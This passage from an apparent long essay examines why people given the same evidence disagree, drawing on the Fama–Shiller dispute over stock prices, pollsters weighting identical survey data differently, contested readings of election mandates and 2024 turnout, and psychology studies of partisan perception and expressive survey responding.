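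In 1981 Shiller compared share prices since 1871 with the value that later dividends would have justified. If prices are good forecasts, that value should equal the price plus an error that nobody could have foreseen. The error adds variance, so prices should vary less than the value they forecast. Shiller found that they varied far more, by five to thirteen times on his measures. Other economists disputed his statistics, but Shiller and Fama, working with different co-authors, both later found a related pattern. Returns tend to be low in the years after prices are high relative to dividends, and high after prices are low.

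Fama and Shiller accept this pattern but explain it differently. Suppose a share will pay £5 a year for ever and investors require a return of 5 per cent, so its price is £100. A recession then begins and the price falls to £80, although the dividend remains £5. On Fama's account, people who fear for their jobs demand more compensation for holding risky shares, so they now require 6.25 per cent and £80 is the right price. On Shiller's account, the required return is still 5 per cent, but gloom has spread among investors and pushed the price £20 too low. Someone who buys at £80 earns 6.25 per cent a year in both cases, so the price, dividend and return are not enough to tell which account is correct.

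To test whether a market is efficient, a researcher has to compare actual returns with the returns investors should have expected, which requires a model of expected returns. If actual and expected returns differ, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. A match is not conclusive either, because a bad model could hide an inefficient market. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and Fama has stressed it since 1970.

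More data resolves these disagreements only slowly. Records that begin in 1871 contain about fifteen separate decades, a small sample for a dispute about ten-year returns. Even finance researchers given identical trading data reach different estimates.

Evidence other than prices can do more to settle the dispute between Fama and Shiller. If investors knowingly require higher returns in recessions, they should say that they expect higher returns when the economy is weak. In earlier surveys cited by Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart, people instead expected higher returns when the economy was growing or when shares had recently risen. This favours Shiller, but a defender of Fama could answer that the people who fill in surveys may not be the ones who set prices, or that their answers may not reveal the return they would insist on. Economists have also built testable models of Fama's account that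 specify in advance how much extra return investors want in a recession. When one fails, though, its supporters can try another measure of risk, so a failed test rarely ends the dispute.

### Mistakes and rival models

Some of these differences may be mistakes, such as forgetting that a share now costs more, rather than different models of the stock market. Aumann raised a similar possibility about his own theorem. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing, which might count against the assumption of a common prior. But they might instead suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

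The Nike results best support this objection. Few experts reasoned as the households did, and a short lesson changed some households' answers. Recent research cited in the 2024 version also suggests that earnings news no longer predicts later returns for large companies over the periods in question. ECONtribute's *Good news, false expectations?* (2026), a press release from the research group behind the study, says that the households' argument "does not hold water". The more cautious 2024 version did not say which reasoning was correct, because a person can reach a plausible forecast for the wrong reasons.

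A field experiment gives the objection some further support. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) surveyed customers of an online bank, who disagreed about whether rises and falls in the market tend to continue or to reverse. The researchers told half of them that, in the past, one period's return had been almost useless for predicting the next. This had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Among customers who had expected falls to reverse, those told this fact bought significantly less during the Covid-19 crash some months later than those who were not. A single fact thus reduced the disagreement, though only in part. Because markets soon recovered, the customers with the more accurate belief may have earned less than the others, in which case they would not have learned from their returns that it was accurate.

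A mistake that many people share and act on is still a model in the sense used here, because people use it to explain and predict. It can also be hard to correct. After the lesson on prices, three in five participants still expected higher returns, and people with more financial knowledge were, if anything, more likely to reason from earnings. The objection does change the remedy, because teaching can correct an error but cannot show which of two models is right when both fit the evidence equally well.

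The objection is weaker against the other results. Among the experts who considered a rise in interest rates, 72 per cent expected unemployment to rise and 15 per cent expected it to fall. Some of the minority may have made a mistake, but they had the same figures and most of them had studied economics for years. The studies of trading volume neither support nor weaken the objection, because two investors can trade on different interpretations whether or not either has made an error. The fund managers disagreed about whether the market had fully absorbed the news, and Fama and Shiller would disagree about which of them were wrong.

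## Elections: agreement on the count, disagreement on the meaning

Pollsters find out how wrong they were within days or weeks of an election, because officials count the votes and publish the totals. A dispute about ten-year share returns, by contrast, can outlast the people having it. But ballots don't record voters' reasons, so people can go on arguing about why the voters chose as they did, and what they wanted the winner to do, long after the winner takes office.

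### Five readings of one Florida poll

In September 2016 Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* sent the raw answers from a poll of 867 likely voters in Florida to four other groups of pollsters and asked each to estimate the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who belonged to one of the groups, lists the four estimates alongside the newspaper's own in *Trump +1 in Florida*.

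| Pollsters | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton by 4 points |
| Franklin | Clinton by 3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton by 1 |
| *New York Times* and Siena College | Clinton by 1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump by 1 |

All five had the same respondents' answers to the same questions, so neither sampling luck nor wording can explain the spread. They differed in how they corrected the sample.

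The people who answer a poll never quite match the people who will vote, so pollsters weight the responses. If a sample contains too many men, they count each man a little less and each woman a little more, as Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024. Does it matter?* (2024) explains.

| Registered as | Share of sample | Share of voter roll | Weight | Support for the Democrat |
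|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 45% | 40% | 0.89 | 90% |
| Republican | 35% | 40% | 1.14 | 10% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 50% |

Without weights, the Democrat leads by 54 to 46 among the 1,000 respondents. Each group's weight is its share of the roll divided by its share of the sample. After weighting, registered Democrats contribute 36 points to the Democrat's total (40 per cent of the roll times 90 per cent support), Republicans contribute 4 and the rest contribute 10. The total is 50 per cent, which eliminates the eight-point lead.

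Some registered voters will stay at home, so the pollster also needs a likely-voter model, which estimates each respondent's chance of voting. Suppose she expects 80 per cent of Democrats to vote, 90 per cent of Republicans and 60 per cent of the rest. Out of every 100 people on the roll, 32 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 12 others would then vote. The Democrat would get 38.4 of those 80 votes, or 48 per cent, and lose by four points. A colleague who expected equal turnout in all three groups would still report a tie, and neither could check their turnout assumptions until after the election.

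Gelman's group found more registered Democrats among the 867 respondents than it expected among Florida's voters, based on the 2012 electorate and likely changes since. Its estimate favoured Trump mainly because it adjusted for party registration. Gelman also thought the five groups disagreed less than they seemed to. Their estimates of the gap between the candidates had a standard deviation of about two points, which is only about one point on either candidate's share.

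Trump won Florida by 49.0 per cent to 47.8. Gelman's group had come closest, but this is weak evidence for its method, because one of five estimates spread over five points will probably land near the result whatever its merits. With 867 respondents, sampling error can also move the gap by six or seven points either way, so even the estimate that put Clinton ahead by four was compatible with the outcome. Voters also had about seven weeks to change their minds. In *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift*, Gelman (2016) wrote after the election that he had not taken the Florida estimate too seriously because it was only one poll, though perhaps he should have. He noted that some pollsters who adjusted for party identification had still overestimated Clinton's vote.

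### Eight points from one poll, and agreement among hundreds

A single analyst can produce an even wider range. In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters’ decisions*, the political scientist Josh Clinton (2024) weighted the same 1,718 respondents from an October 2024 national survey in several defensible ways.

| Weighting | Kamala Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points |
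| Demographics of 2016 voters | 7.3 |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 |
| Demographics of 2022 voters | 8.8 |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, assuming 15% new voters | 6.7 |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, assuming 5% new voters | 5.2 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's figures for party identification | 3.9 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's figures for party identification | 0.9 |

The last two rows differ only in which polling organisation supplied the benchmark. Pew had the two parties almost level, while Gallup had Republicans three points ahead. Adding a likely-voter weight changed these results by less than half a point.

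Trump won the national vote by about a point and a half, so every version in the table had the wrong candidate ahead. Josh Clinton had described one way this could happen. Weighting assumes that people who answer a poll hold the same views as similar people who don't. If independents who support Trump dislike taking polls, giving more weight to the independents who do answer makes the estimate worse, and all the versions would share this bias.

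The same choices had smaller effects across the industry. Good Authority compared national polls from the summer and autumn of 2024 and found that weighting by past vote or party affiliation moved the margin by a fifth of a point or less on average. A balanced sample needs little correction, but Josh Clinton's still had 40 per cent Democrats and 31 per cent Republicans after he adjusted for demographics.

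In 2025 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research reviewed the polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. State presidential polls missed the margin by 3.0 points on average, their best result since 1944. They also agreed closely with one another. In the swing states, their standard deviation around each state's average was 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 in 2016. The task force concluded that pollsters agreed mainly because they had adopted similar methods. Some observers suspected pollsters of copying their rivals, but copying should have made each poll closer to the polls published just before it than to those published just after, and the task force found no such pattern.

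The surveys agreed much less about how different groups were voting. AAPOR reports that some had Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters and others had her behind. Estimates for young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points between firms. Small subsamples account for some of this, but firms also differed in how they weighted respondents, worded questions and defined each group. Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* calls the effect of weighting "squeezing the balloon", because surveys with identical overall results often differ widely on the groups within them.

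Suppose Hispanic voters make up a tenth of the electorate and white voters seven tenths. One firm's poll has Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters, and another's has her tied. This difference lowers her overall margin in the second poll by 2.5 points, but a margin 3.6 points better among white voters would offset it. The firms would then publish the same overall margin but describe different electorates. The official count cannot show which description is right, because the ballot is secret and officials do not tally votes by ethnicity.

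Pollsters who agreed on the margin still erred in the same direction. Across all contests in 2024 they overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, and it was the third presidential election in a row in which they underestimated Republicans. Most had assumed that the electorate would resemble 2020's. Republican-affiliated firms came slightly closer than others, but the task force found no such advantage in 2022, when polls did not lean towards the Democrats. A firm whose polls always favour one party will look skilful whenever its rivals' polls favour the other. Polls weighted by party registration, the method Gelman's group had used in Florida, were sometimes less accurate than others in 2024.

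Even when polls are clearly wrong, the cause can remain uncertain. In 2016 Trump's share of the two-party vote was about two points higher than the polls had suggested. Gelman lists several possible reasons, including higher turnout among Trump's supporters, their reluctance to answer polls, and voters who abandoned a third party. He estimated that late decisions added about half a point to Trump's share, since 14 per cent of voters in the exit poll said they had decided in the last week, and they favoured Trump by 48 to 41. The other causes could have made up the rest in many different proportions.

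### What a mandate would require

Election winners often claim a mandate, meaning an instruction from the voters to carry out the winner's policies. On election night in 1980, the incoming vice-president announced that Ronald Reagan had a mandate for peace, prosperity, opportunity and hope, among other things. Dahl (1988) points out in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* that just under 51 per cent of voters had chosen Reagan. John F. Kennedy, who won less than half of the popular vote in 1960, held that a margin of one vote would still be a mandate.

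In *Interpreting Elections* (1983), the political scientist Stanley Kelley set out the conditions for an election to give the winner a mandate. It would have to carry messages about policy "plain to all and specific enough to be directive" (quoted by Dahl), and those messages would have to reflect stable opinions shared by more than a bare majority. Kelley thought surveys could test this, and he used them to examine the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Some of the winners' main policies had the support of large majorities of the people who cared about them, but no more than 21 per cent of respondents gave any one of these policies as a reason for liking Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties. In 1980, many of Reagan's voters were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter than for Reagan, and the surveys did not show the shift to conservatism that commentators had announced.

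Kelley's test is strict, because people answering an open question may not mention everything that influenced them. A looser test would require only that most voters supported the policy, but this would not show that the policy won any votes.

A candidate can even win when each of his policies is opposed by most voters. Suppose five voters care equally about taxes, trade and schools, and each votes for the candidate they agree with on most issues. The first agrees with the winner on taxes and trade, the second on taxes and schools, and the third on trade and schools. The other two agree with him on nothing. He wins three votes to two, although only two of the five agree with him on any single issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and it can't be detected from the vote total alone.

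Knowing what voters like does not fully explain why they vote as they do. Kelley and Mirer (1974), in *The Simple Act of Voting*, used pre-election interviews in which people said what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Kelley and Mirer counted every remark equally, predicted a vote for the candidate who came out ahead, and broke ties by party affiliation. Across the four presidential elections from 1952 to 1964, this rule correctly predicted 88 per cent of votes. Yet they began by admitting that political scientists could predict votes far better than they could explain them. If a voter names three things in one candidate's favour and two in the other's, the rule can predict her vote correctly without showing which of the three mattered most.

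### Eighty explanations of a landslide

In 1984 Reagan beat Walter Mondale by 18 points. The political scientist Marjorie Hershey found more than 80 explanations for the result in newspapers in the weeks after the election, but only about ten two months later, according to Pacific Standard's *Explaining an Election, 1984 Edition*. The remaining explanations concerned the candidates' personalities, Mondale's promise to raise taxes, and the charge that Democrats cared more about "special interests", mainly racial minorities, than about working-class white voters.

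Political scientists later gave much of the credit to the economy, which had grown by 7 per cent that year. *The Mutable Mandate* (Thomas and Baas, 2007) describes why the press may settle on a different explanation. Reporters have to explain the result at once, so they rely on exit polls, on campaign staff with a story to promote, and on one another. None of this makes them especially likely to choose the true explanation. About 70 explanations disappeared in two months, before the publication of detailed academic studies that might have refuted some of them.

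Thomas and Baas looked for the same narrowing after George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. Early in 2005 they asked forty people, mostly politics students but also some political scientists and reporters, to rank 35 statements about why he had won. Statistical analysis of the rankings found eight stories. The first contrast was between eleven liberal Democrats, who blamed voters for ignoring their own interests, and three conservative Republicans. This suggests that party loyalty shaped what people believed, though a simple party split would have produced two stories rather than eight. A second study six months later only partly supported the idea that explanations narrow over time.

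Belief in a mandate can affect policy even if voters never gave one. In 1981 the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, said the record showed no mandate for Reagan, but "Congress thinks there was and it's reacting in that manner" (quoted in King, 2016, *Searching for Evidence of a Presidential Mandate*). Congress enacted Reagan's economic programme before political scientists had published their analyses of the 1980 vote.

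Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, examined what makes Congress treat an election as a mandate. They counted the members who departed from their usual voting pattern at the start of each Congress since the 1960s. Members responded more to signs that public opinion had moved than to a president's own claim of a mandate. They learned little from a landslide that everyone expected, such as Nixon's in 1972. The Monkey Cage's *Does Obama Have a “Mandate”?* (2008) reports that a later book by Grossback and colleagues counts only 1964, 1980 and 1994 as true mandate elections, and that the effect on voting in Congress soon faded.

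### Turnout or changed minds in 2024

Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by 49.8 per cent to 48.3, after losing it by four and a half points in 2020. Analysts still disagree about whether nonvoters would also have preferred him, and about whether he gained mainly because Democrats did not vote or because people changed their minds.

Each source of election data is incomplete. State voter files show who voted but not for whom, and county returns give vote totals but not how each person voted. Surveys ask people whether and how they voted, but respondents may misremember or refuse to answer. The Pew Research Center and the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, therefore match their respondents to voter files to confirm who voted.

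David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, said in March 2025 that Trump would have won by nearly five points if everyone had voted. Pew's study of confirmed voters, published that June, gave this claim weaker support, finding that 44 per cent of non-voters preferred Trump and 40 per cent Harris. The political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach, using the Cooperative Election Study, argued instead that non-voters had not swung to the Republicans.

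A small difference between surveys can reverse the conclusion about who would have led with full turnout. About 64 per cent of eligible citizens voted. If everyone had voted, Trump would have led by about 2.4 points if the other 36 per cent had favoured him by four points, but Harris would have led by about half a point if they had favoured her by four. The answer depends on people who are hard to survey and whose preferences no official counts. AAPOR found that people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 leaned Republican, and that polls underestimated how many of them there would be. But because these people chose to vote, they may not be representative of those who didn't.

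The second dispute is partly about how to account for the change in votes between 2020 and 2024. Pew found that 15 per cent of Biden's 2020 voters did not vote in 2024 and 5 per cent switched to Trump. Among Trump's 2020 voters, 11 per cent did not vote and 3 per cent switched to Harris. New voters favoured Trump by 54 per cent to 42. Applying these rates to Biden's 81 million voters and Trump's 74 million gives a rough breakdown of the change.

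| Change since 2020 | Gain for Trump in the margin |
|---|---|
| More Biden voters than Trump voters stayed at home | About 4 million votes |
| More people switched to Trump than away from him | About 4 million |
| About 18 million new voters favoured Trump | About 2 million |

The total is close to the actual change of 9.3 million votes. Net switchers number fewer than 2 million, but each one changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

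Someone who thinks turnout decided the election can point out that the first and third rows together make up more than half of the change. Michael Podhorzer, a former political director of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, has argued that Harris lost because people who had turned out against Trump in 2020 stayed at home. AAPOR's finding that turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had leaned towards Biden fits this account. But it also fits the rival account, because a Biden voter who lost faith in the Democrats and stayed at home belongs in the first row even though she had changed her mind. If many such people would have voted for Trump or a third party, getting them to the polls would not have won Harris the election.

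The two accounts imply different advice, so a campaign could test them. It could choose precincts at random, urge lapsed Democratic voters there to vote, and compare the results with those of other precincts. But it would have to run the test at a later election, with other candidates, so either side could reasonably say that 2024 had been different.

### What the count changed

Pollsters changed their methods after seeing the results. In 2016 only about half of national polls weighted by education, and many samples contained too many graduates, who favoured Hillary Clinton. By 2024, 83 per cent did, according to Good Authority. The share that weighted by past vote or party affiliation rose from a quarter to about three quarters. The average error of state presidential polls fell from 5.7 points in 2016 to 4.8 in 2020 and 3.0 in 2024. However, weighting by education did not prevent a larger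 error in national polls in 2020, and each election gives pollsters only one result by which to judge many choices of method.

The Democrats who explained the defeat of 1984 had no such figure to check their explanations against. Those who blamed the party's closeness to minorities promoted Super Tuesday, a group of early primaries held mostly in the South, partly to strengthen more conservative candidates. According to Pacific Standard, it first helped Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, who won the nomination in 1988. Four years later it helped Bill Clinton, who had criticised the influence of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson and promised to "end welfare as we know it". Clinton's victory in 1992 does not by itself confirm their explanation, because he was also running against a president whom many voters blamed for a weak economy. Thomas and Baas studied how people explained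 that victory and found four different explanations.

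## Different models or different loyalties

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans gave Thomas and Baas contrasting explanations of George W. Bush's re-election, though both groups had seen the same returns. They may have had different models of the electorate, but they may also have preferred whatever explanation suited their party. If loyalty is the main reason people who watch the same events disagree, training and limited vision explain little of the disagreement.

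Loyalty could affect an observer's account by changing what she perceives, what she concludes, or only what she says. Suppose a football fan watches a player on her own team make a late tackle. She may fail to notice that it was late. She may notice but blame a slippery pitch. Or she may know that it was a foul and deny it in the pub afterwards, where she and a rival fan seem to disagree although they believe the same thing.

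### One football match and two counts of the fouls

On 23 November 1951 Princeton's football team beat Dartmouth's in a rough game. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Each college's student newspaper blamed the other side. A week later Hastorf and Cantril gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students (*They Saw a Game*, 1954). At Princeton 93 per cent called the game rough and dirty, compared with 42 per cent at Dartmouth. Of the Princeton students, 86 per cent said Dartmouth had started the rough play, while 53 per cent of the Dartmouth students blamed both teams.

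These answers might only show that the students had read different newspapers, so Hastorf and Cantril showed the same film of the game to new groups at both colleges and asked them to mark every infraction as they watched.

| Viewers | Average infractions by Dartmouth | Average infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

A Dartmouth alumnus who previewed the film elsewhere could not find the fouls he had heard about, and telegraphed to ask for the part he thought had been cut. Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe. Their figures don't support that strong a claim. The two groups counted almost the same number of fouls by Princeton, although Dartmouth's supporters had reason to find more. Princeton students also differed widely among themselves about Dartmouth's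 fouls (a standard deviation of 5.7), so something besides loyalty must have affected their counts. The referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to what the Princeton students saw than to what the Dartmouth students saw.

The study counts somewhat against the training premise, since students who had played football gave much the same answers to the questionnaire as those who had not. It cannot show whether the Dartmouth students missed fouls or saw the contact and excused it, because marking an infraction requires both seeing the contact and judging it to be a foul. It also cannot separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of what students had heard, because they had been hearing their own college's version of events for at least two weeks before they saw the film.

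### One protest and two causes

Random assignment can deal with that last problem. For *‘They Saw a Protest’*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) showed everyone the same video of a demonstration. Half the viewers believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The others believed they were outside a campus recruitment office, protesting against the military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from serving. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, viewers acted as jurors in the demonstrators' lawsuit against the police for breaking up the protest. The police said the demonstrators had threatened onlookers and blocked the building's entrance.

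Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did viewers who shared an outlook but had been told the demonstrators were protesting for different causes.

The disagreement among people with the same outlook is hard to explain by training alone. They were randomly assigned a cause, so the two groups should have had much the same habits of attention, and they saw identical footage. A police officer who has learned to watch a suspect's legs will presumably watch them whatever the placards say, but here what people took to be the facts changed with the placards.

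The viewers' perception may not have changed. Like the jurors in the Rodney King case, they had to decide whether a movement was a threat, and two people can see the same step forward and classify it differently. Firestone and Scholl doubt that desires alter sight, so it seems safer to infer that the viewers' conclusions changed.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how conviction affects the way people weigh research. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original design and results alongside their own replication in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Lord and his colleagues picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and the other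 finding that it did not. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result, then read about the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other. Opponents rated the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points better. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that balanced evidence polarises people.

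The finding of lopsided ratings has held up well, but the claim that the two sides moved apart has not. In the 1979 study, students who had seen only a result card said they had moved towards that result, and the two sides diverged only after reading the details and criticisms. The study also relied on students' own estimates of how their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found polarisation in such self-reports too in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), but according to Guess and Coppock, replications that measured attitudes before and after have not found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that genuine polarisation does occur in individuals but is infrequent.

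Guess and Coppock's main complaint is that the original study had no control group, since every student read one study on each side. When they repeated it with 118 people online, they got the same pattern, with even larger reported shifts. They then compared participants they had randomly assigned to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Among people who began with moderate views, belief in deterrence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each study that found it, and fell by about as much for each study that did not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved towards the evidence.

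People judge research they dislike more harshly, but it still tends to shift their views a little. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found this partisan bias among both liberals and conservatives.

### Answers that people may not believe

The clearest case of loyalty changing only what people say comes from Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Trump's press secretary insisted that the crowd was the largest ever to witness an inauguration, although photographs showed many more people at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017). They showed everyone an unlabeled photograph of each crowd, and asked half of them which inauguration each photograph came from and the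 other half only which photograph had more people.

| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

A Trump voter who had never seen the photographs might honestly guess that the fuller one showed Trump's inauguration. But anyone looking at them can see which has more people, so Schaffner and Luks treat wrong answers to that question as "expressive responding", which means using a factual question to show support for a side. Among Trump voters, 85 per cent answered correctly. A few of the rest probably misread the question, as some other voters seem to have done, which leaves about one Trump voter in eight who apparently denied what was on the screen.

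Few political questions have an answer that obvious, so for the rest, researchers pay people for correct answers and measure how much the gap between the parties shrinks. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, did this in 2004 and 2008 with questions on topics such as unemployment and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage wrong in the opposite direction. Bias fell from 11.5 points without payment to 6.1 when people received a dollar or two for each correct answer.

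Paying respondents has narrowed the gap much more in some studies than in others. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid small sums for correct answers and, in some cases, for admitting ignorance. Their abstract, which Econlib (2013) quotes, gives average reductions of about 55 and 60 per cent in the two experiments. In pooled data from 44 American studies that used various methods to discourage expressive answers, the average reduction is only about a quarter, or a third in those that paid respondents.

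"Lying" does not quite describe the bias that payment removes, nor does "sincere belief" quite describe the bias that remains. In 2008 Prior and colleagues gave some people no money but told them, in red type, that accurate answers were really important. This cut the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, while payment cut it to 3.8. The request might have worked on people who had been lying, but it might also have worked on people who had been answering carelessly.

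Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, distinguish three reasons why a partisan may give a wrong answer that favors his party. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Obama may say that it rose, which they call cheerleading. If he isn't sure, he may search his memory in a way that turns up mostly bad news about Obama, and stop there, which they call congenial inference. Paying him for correct answers may reduce this by making him search for longer. Or he may know only which party was in power in those years, and use that to make his best guess about unemployment. Paying him will not change that guess, because he is already trying to be right.

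Researchers still disagree about how much of the partisan gap in survey answers is insincere. Malka and Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) that the evidence for insincere answers is limited and ambiguous. The gaps are also smaller than headlines suggest. In Bullock and colleagues' two experiments, the average difference between unpaid Democrats and Republicans was 12 per cent of the largest possible difference in one and 15 per cent in the other.

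### The economy before and after an election

In November 2024 Democrats were much more positive about the American economy than Republicans were. By April 2025, with Trump back in office, this had reversed. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether people believed the views they reported. That April and May, Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. He offered some of them $2 for each correct prediction.

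Without a bonus, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. With the bonus, the gap was 0.38, and the drop was small enough to be chance. The money did have an effect, because people who stood to earn it took longer and looked up more information, but they gave much the same reasons as everyone else. The test could have missed small amounts of cheerleading, but most of the gap appears to be sincere.

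Sincere partisans could still be using different models. Binder, Couture and Smit found that after the election Republican consumers expected much less inflation than Democrats did, and that tariffs and Trump himself were most on people's minds. Someone who thinks tariffs raise prices and someone who trusts Trump to lower them have different models of inflation, even if one or both got their model from their party. A new president gives such people a real reason to change what they expect for the next year.

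An election result is not news about last month's economy. Yet Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026) note in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* that one measure of consumer sentiment had switched along party lines within a week of the 2024 election, while Joe Biden was still president. In surveys covering twelve presidential elections since 1980, they found that views of the national economy repeatedly reversed when the White House changed hands. People's expectations for their own finances and jobs hardly changed, which may be why earlier researchers found no comparable swing in household spending.

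The contrast between national and personal expectations suggests that loyalty and limited information can work together. A person sees her own payslip every month, so her party cannot easily change her view of her own finances. She cannot see the national economy, so her party has more influence over what she believes about it, though her own circumstances also shape that belief. Wang and colleagues estimate that partisan factors account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in people's views of the national economy, and that differences in personal experience account for more. A major weakness of this estimate is that most respondents had not been asked for their party, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from age, income, region and other characteristics. Where they could check, they were right only 57 per cent of the time. Their model allows for such errors, but the 10 per cent figure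 is reliable only if it does so correctly.

### When the same evidence can reasonably drive people apart

Moving apart on the same evidence need not be a sign of bias, though it looks like one in these experiments. The two investors with one company report showed this. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when people who reason correctly should move apart. If two people agree about how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true, and how likely if it were false, the evidence must push them in the same direction. But what the evidence means may also depend on something else, and they may disagree about that.

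Suppose a finance minister announces that a bank is sound. Two depositors agree about how ministers behave:

| | Chance of the announcement if the bank is sound | Chance if it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Candid minister | 60% | 10% |
| Evasive minister, who speaks mainly to stop a panic | 20% | 80% |

The first depositor is 90 per cent sure that this minister is candid and thinks the bank has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. She therefore puts the chance of the announcement at 56 per cent if the bank is sound (0.9 × 60 plus 0.1 × 20) and 17 per cent if it is failing. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the bank rises from 60 to 83 per cent. The second depositor is 90 per cent sure that the minister is evasive and thinks the bank has a 40 per cent chance of being sound. He puts the chance of the announcement at 24 per cent if the bank is sound and 73 per cent if it is failing, so his confidence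 falls from 40 to 18 per cent. Although neither depositor has made a mistake, the announcement has widened the gap between them from 20 points to 65.

This account fits part of the death penalty experiment. A person with good reasons to believe in deterrence should be suspicious of a study that finds none, much as a chemist would doubt a student who reported that water boils at 60 degrees at sea level. That justifies lopsided ratings, but not the two sides moving further apart. If a study is equally likely to err in either direction, one result on each side should cancel out and leave a reader's view unchanged. A supporter of the death penalty would need a further belief to become more convinced, for example that most researchers oppose it, so a study in its favour must have been unusually convincing to get published. An opponent with the reverse belief about researchers would move the other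 way. The students' ratings do not show whether they held any such beliefs.

Different models could also explain the disagreements over the protest and the football match. A viewer who has often read about blocked clinic doors may reasonably consider the protesters' cause when he can't tell whether one of them is in someone's way. Disagreement should follow viewers' beliefs about how each kind of protester usually behaves if different models are responsible, and their approval of the cause if loyalty is. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing a group that viewers like but know to be disorderly.

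Different background beliefs do not explain the disagreement over the inauguration photographs, because no belief about either president changes which photograph shows more people. They can explain why partisans revise their economic forecasts after an election, but not why they would revise their view of the economy in a month that has already passed.

Even where this reply fits, it doesn't rule out loyalty. The second depositor may distrust the minister only because she belongs to the other party. His calculation would then be correct, but its starting number would come from his party loyalty. To find out, one would have to ask how he came to think her evasive and whether her record could change his mind.

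### Why a different model looks like bad faith

Lee Ross, who had worked on the death penalty experiment, and Andrew Ward later used the term naive realism for the way most people explain disagreement to themselves. A naive realist assumes that she sees events as they are. She therefore expects any reasonable person with the same information to agree with her, and if someone doesn't, she concludes that he is uninformed, unable to reason or biased. Persuasion points out a similar idea in Lippmann, that people confuse their simplified pictures of the world with the world itself.

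A 1985 experiment by Ross, Robert Vallone and Mark Lepper shows how this affects the way people judge go-betweens (summarised in Sobel, 2023, *They Saw a Game*). Pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students watched the same television news reports about the massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut by Lebanese Christian militiamen. Each group thought the reports favoured the other. Pro-Israeli students counted more hostile references to Israel and fewer favourable ones, and pro-Palestinian students said much the same about references to their side.

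This is compatible with the death penalty study, where people found support for their own side in mixed evidence, because there they were judging the evidence and here they were judging whether the coverage was fair. Someone who thinks the truth is 80 per cent on her side will find the arguments for it stronger. For the same reason, she will think a reporter who gives each side half the time has given the other side 30 percentage points more than it deserves.

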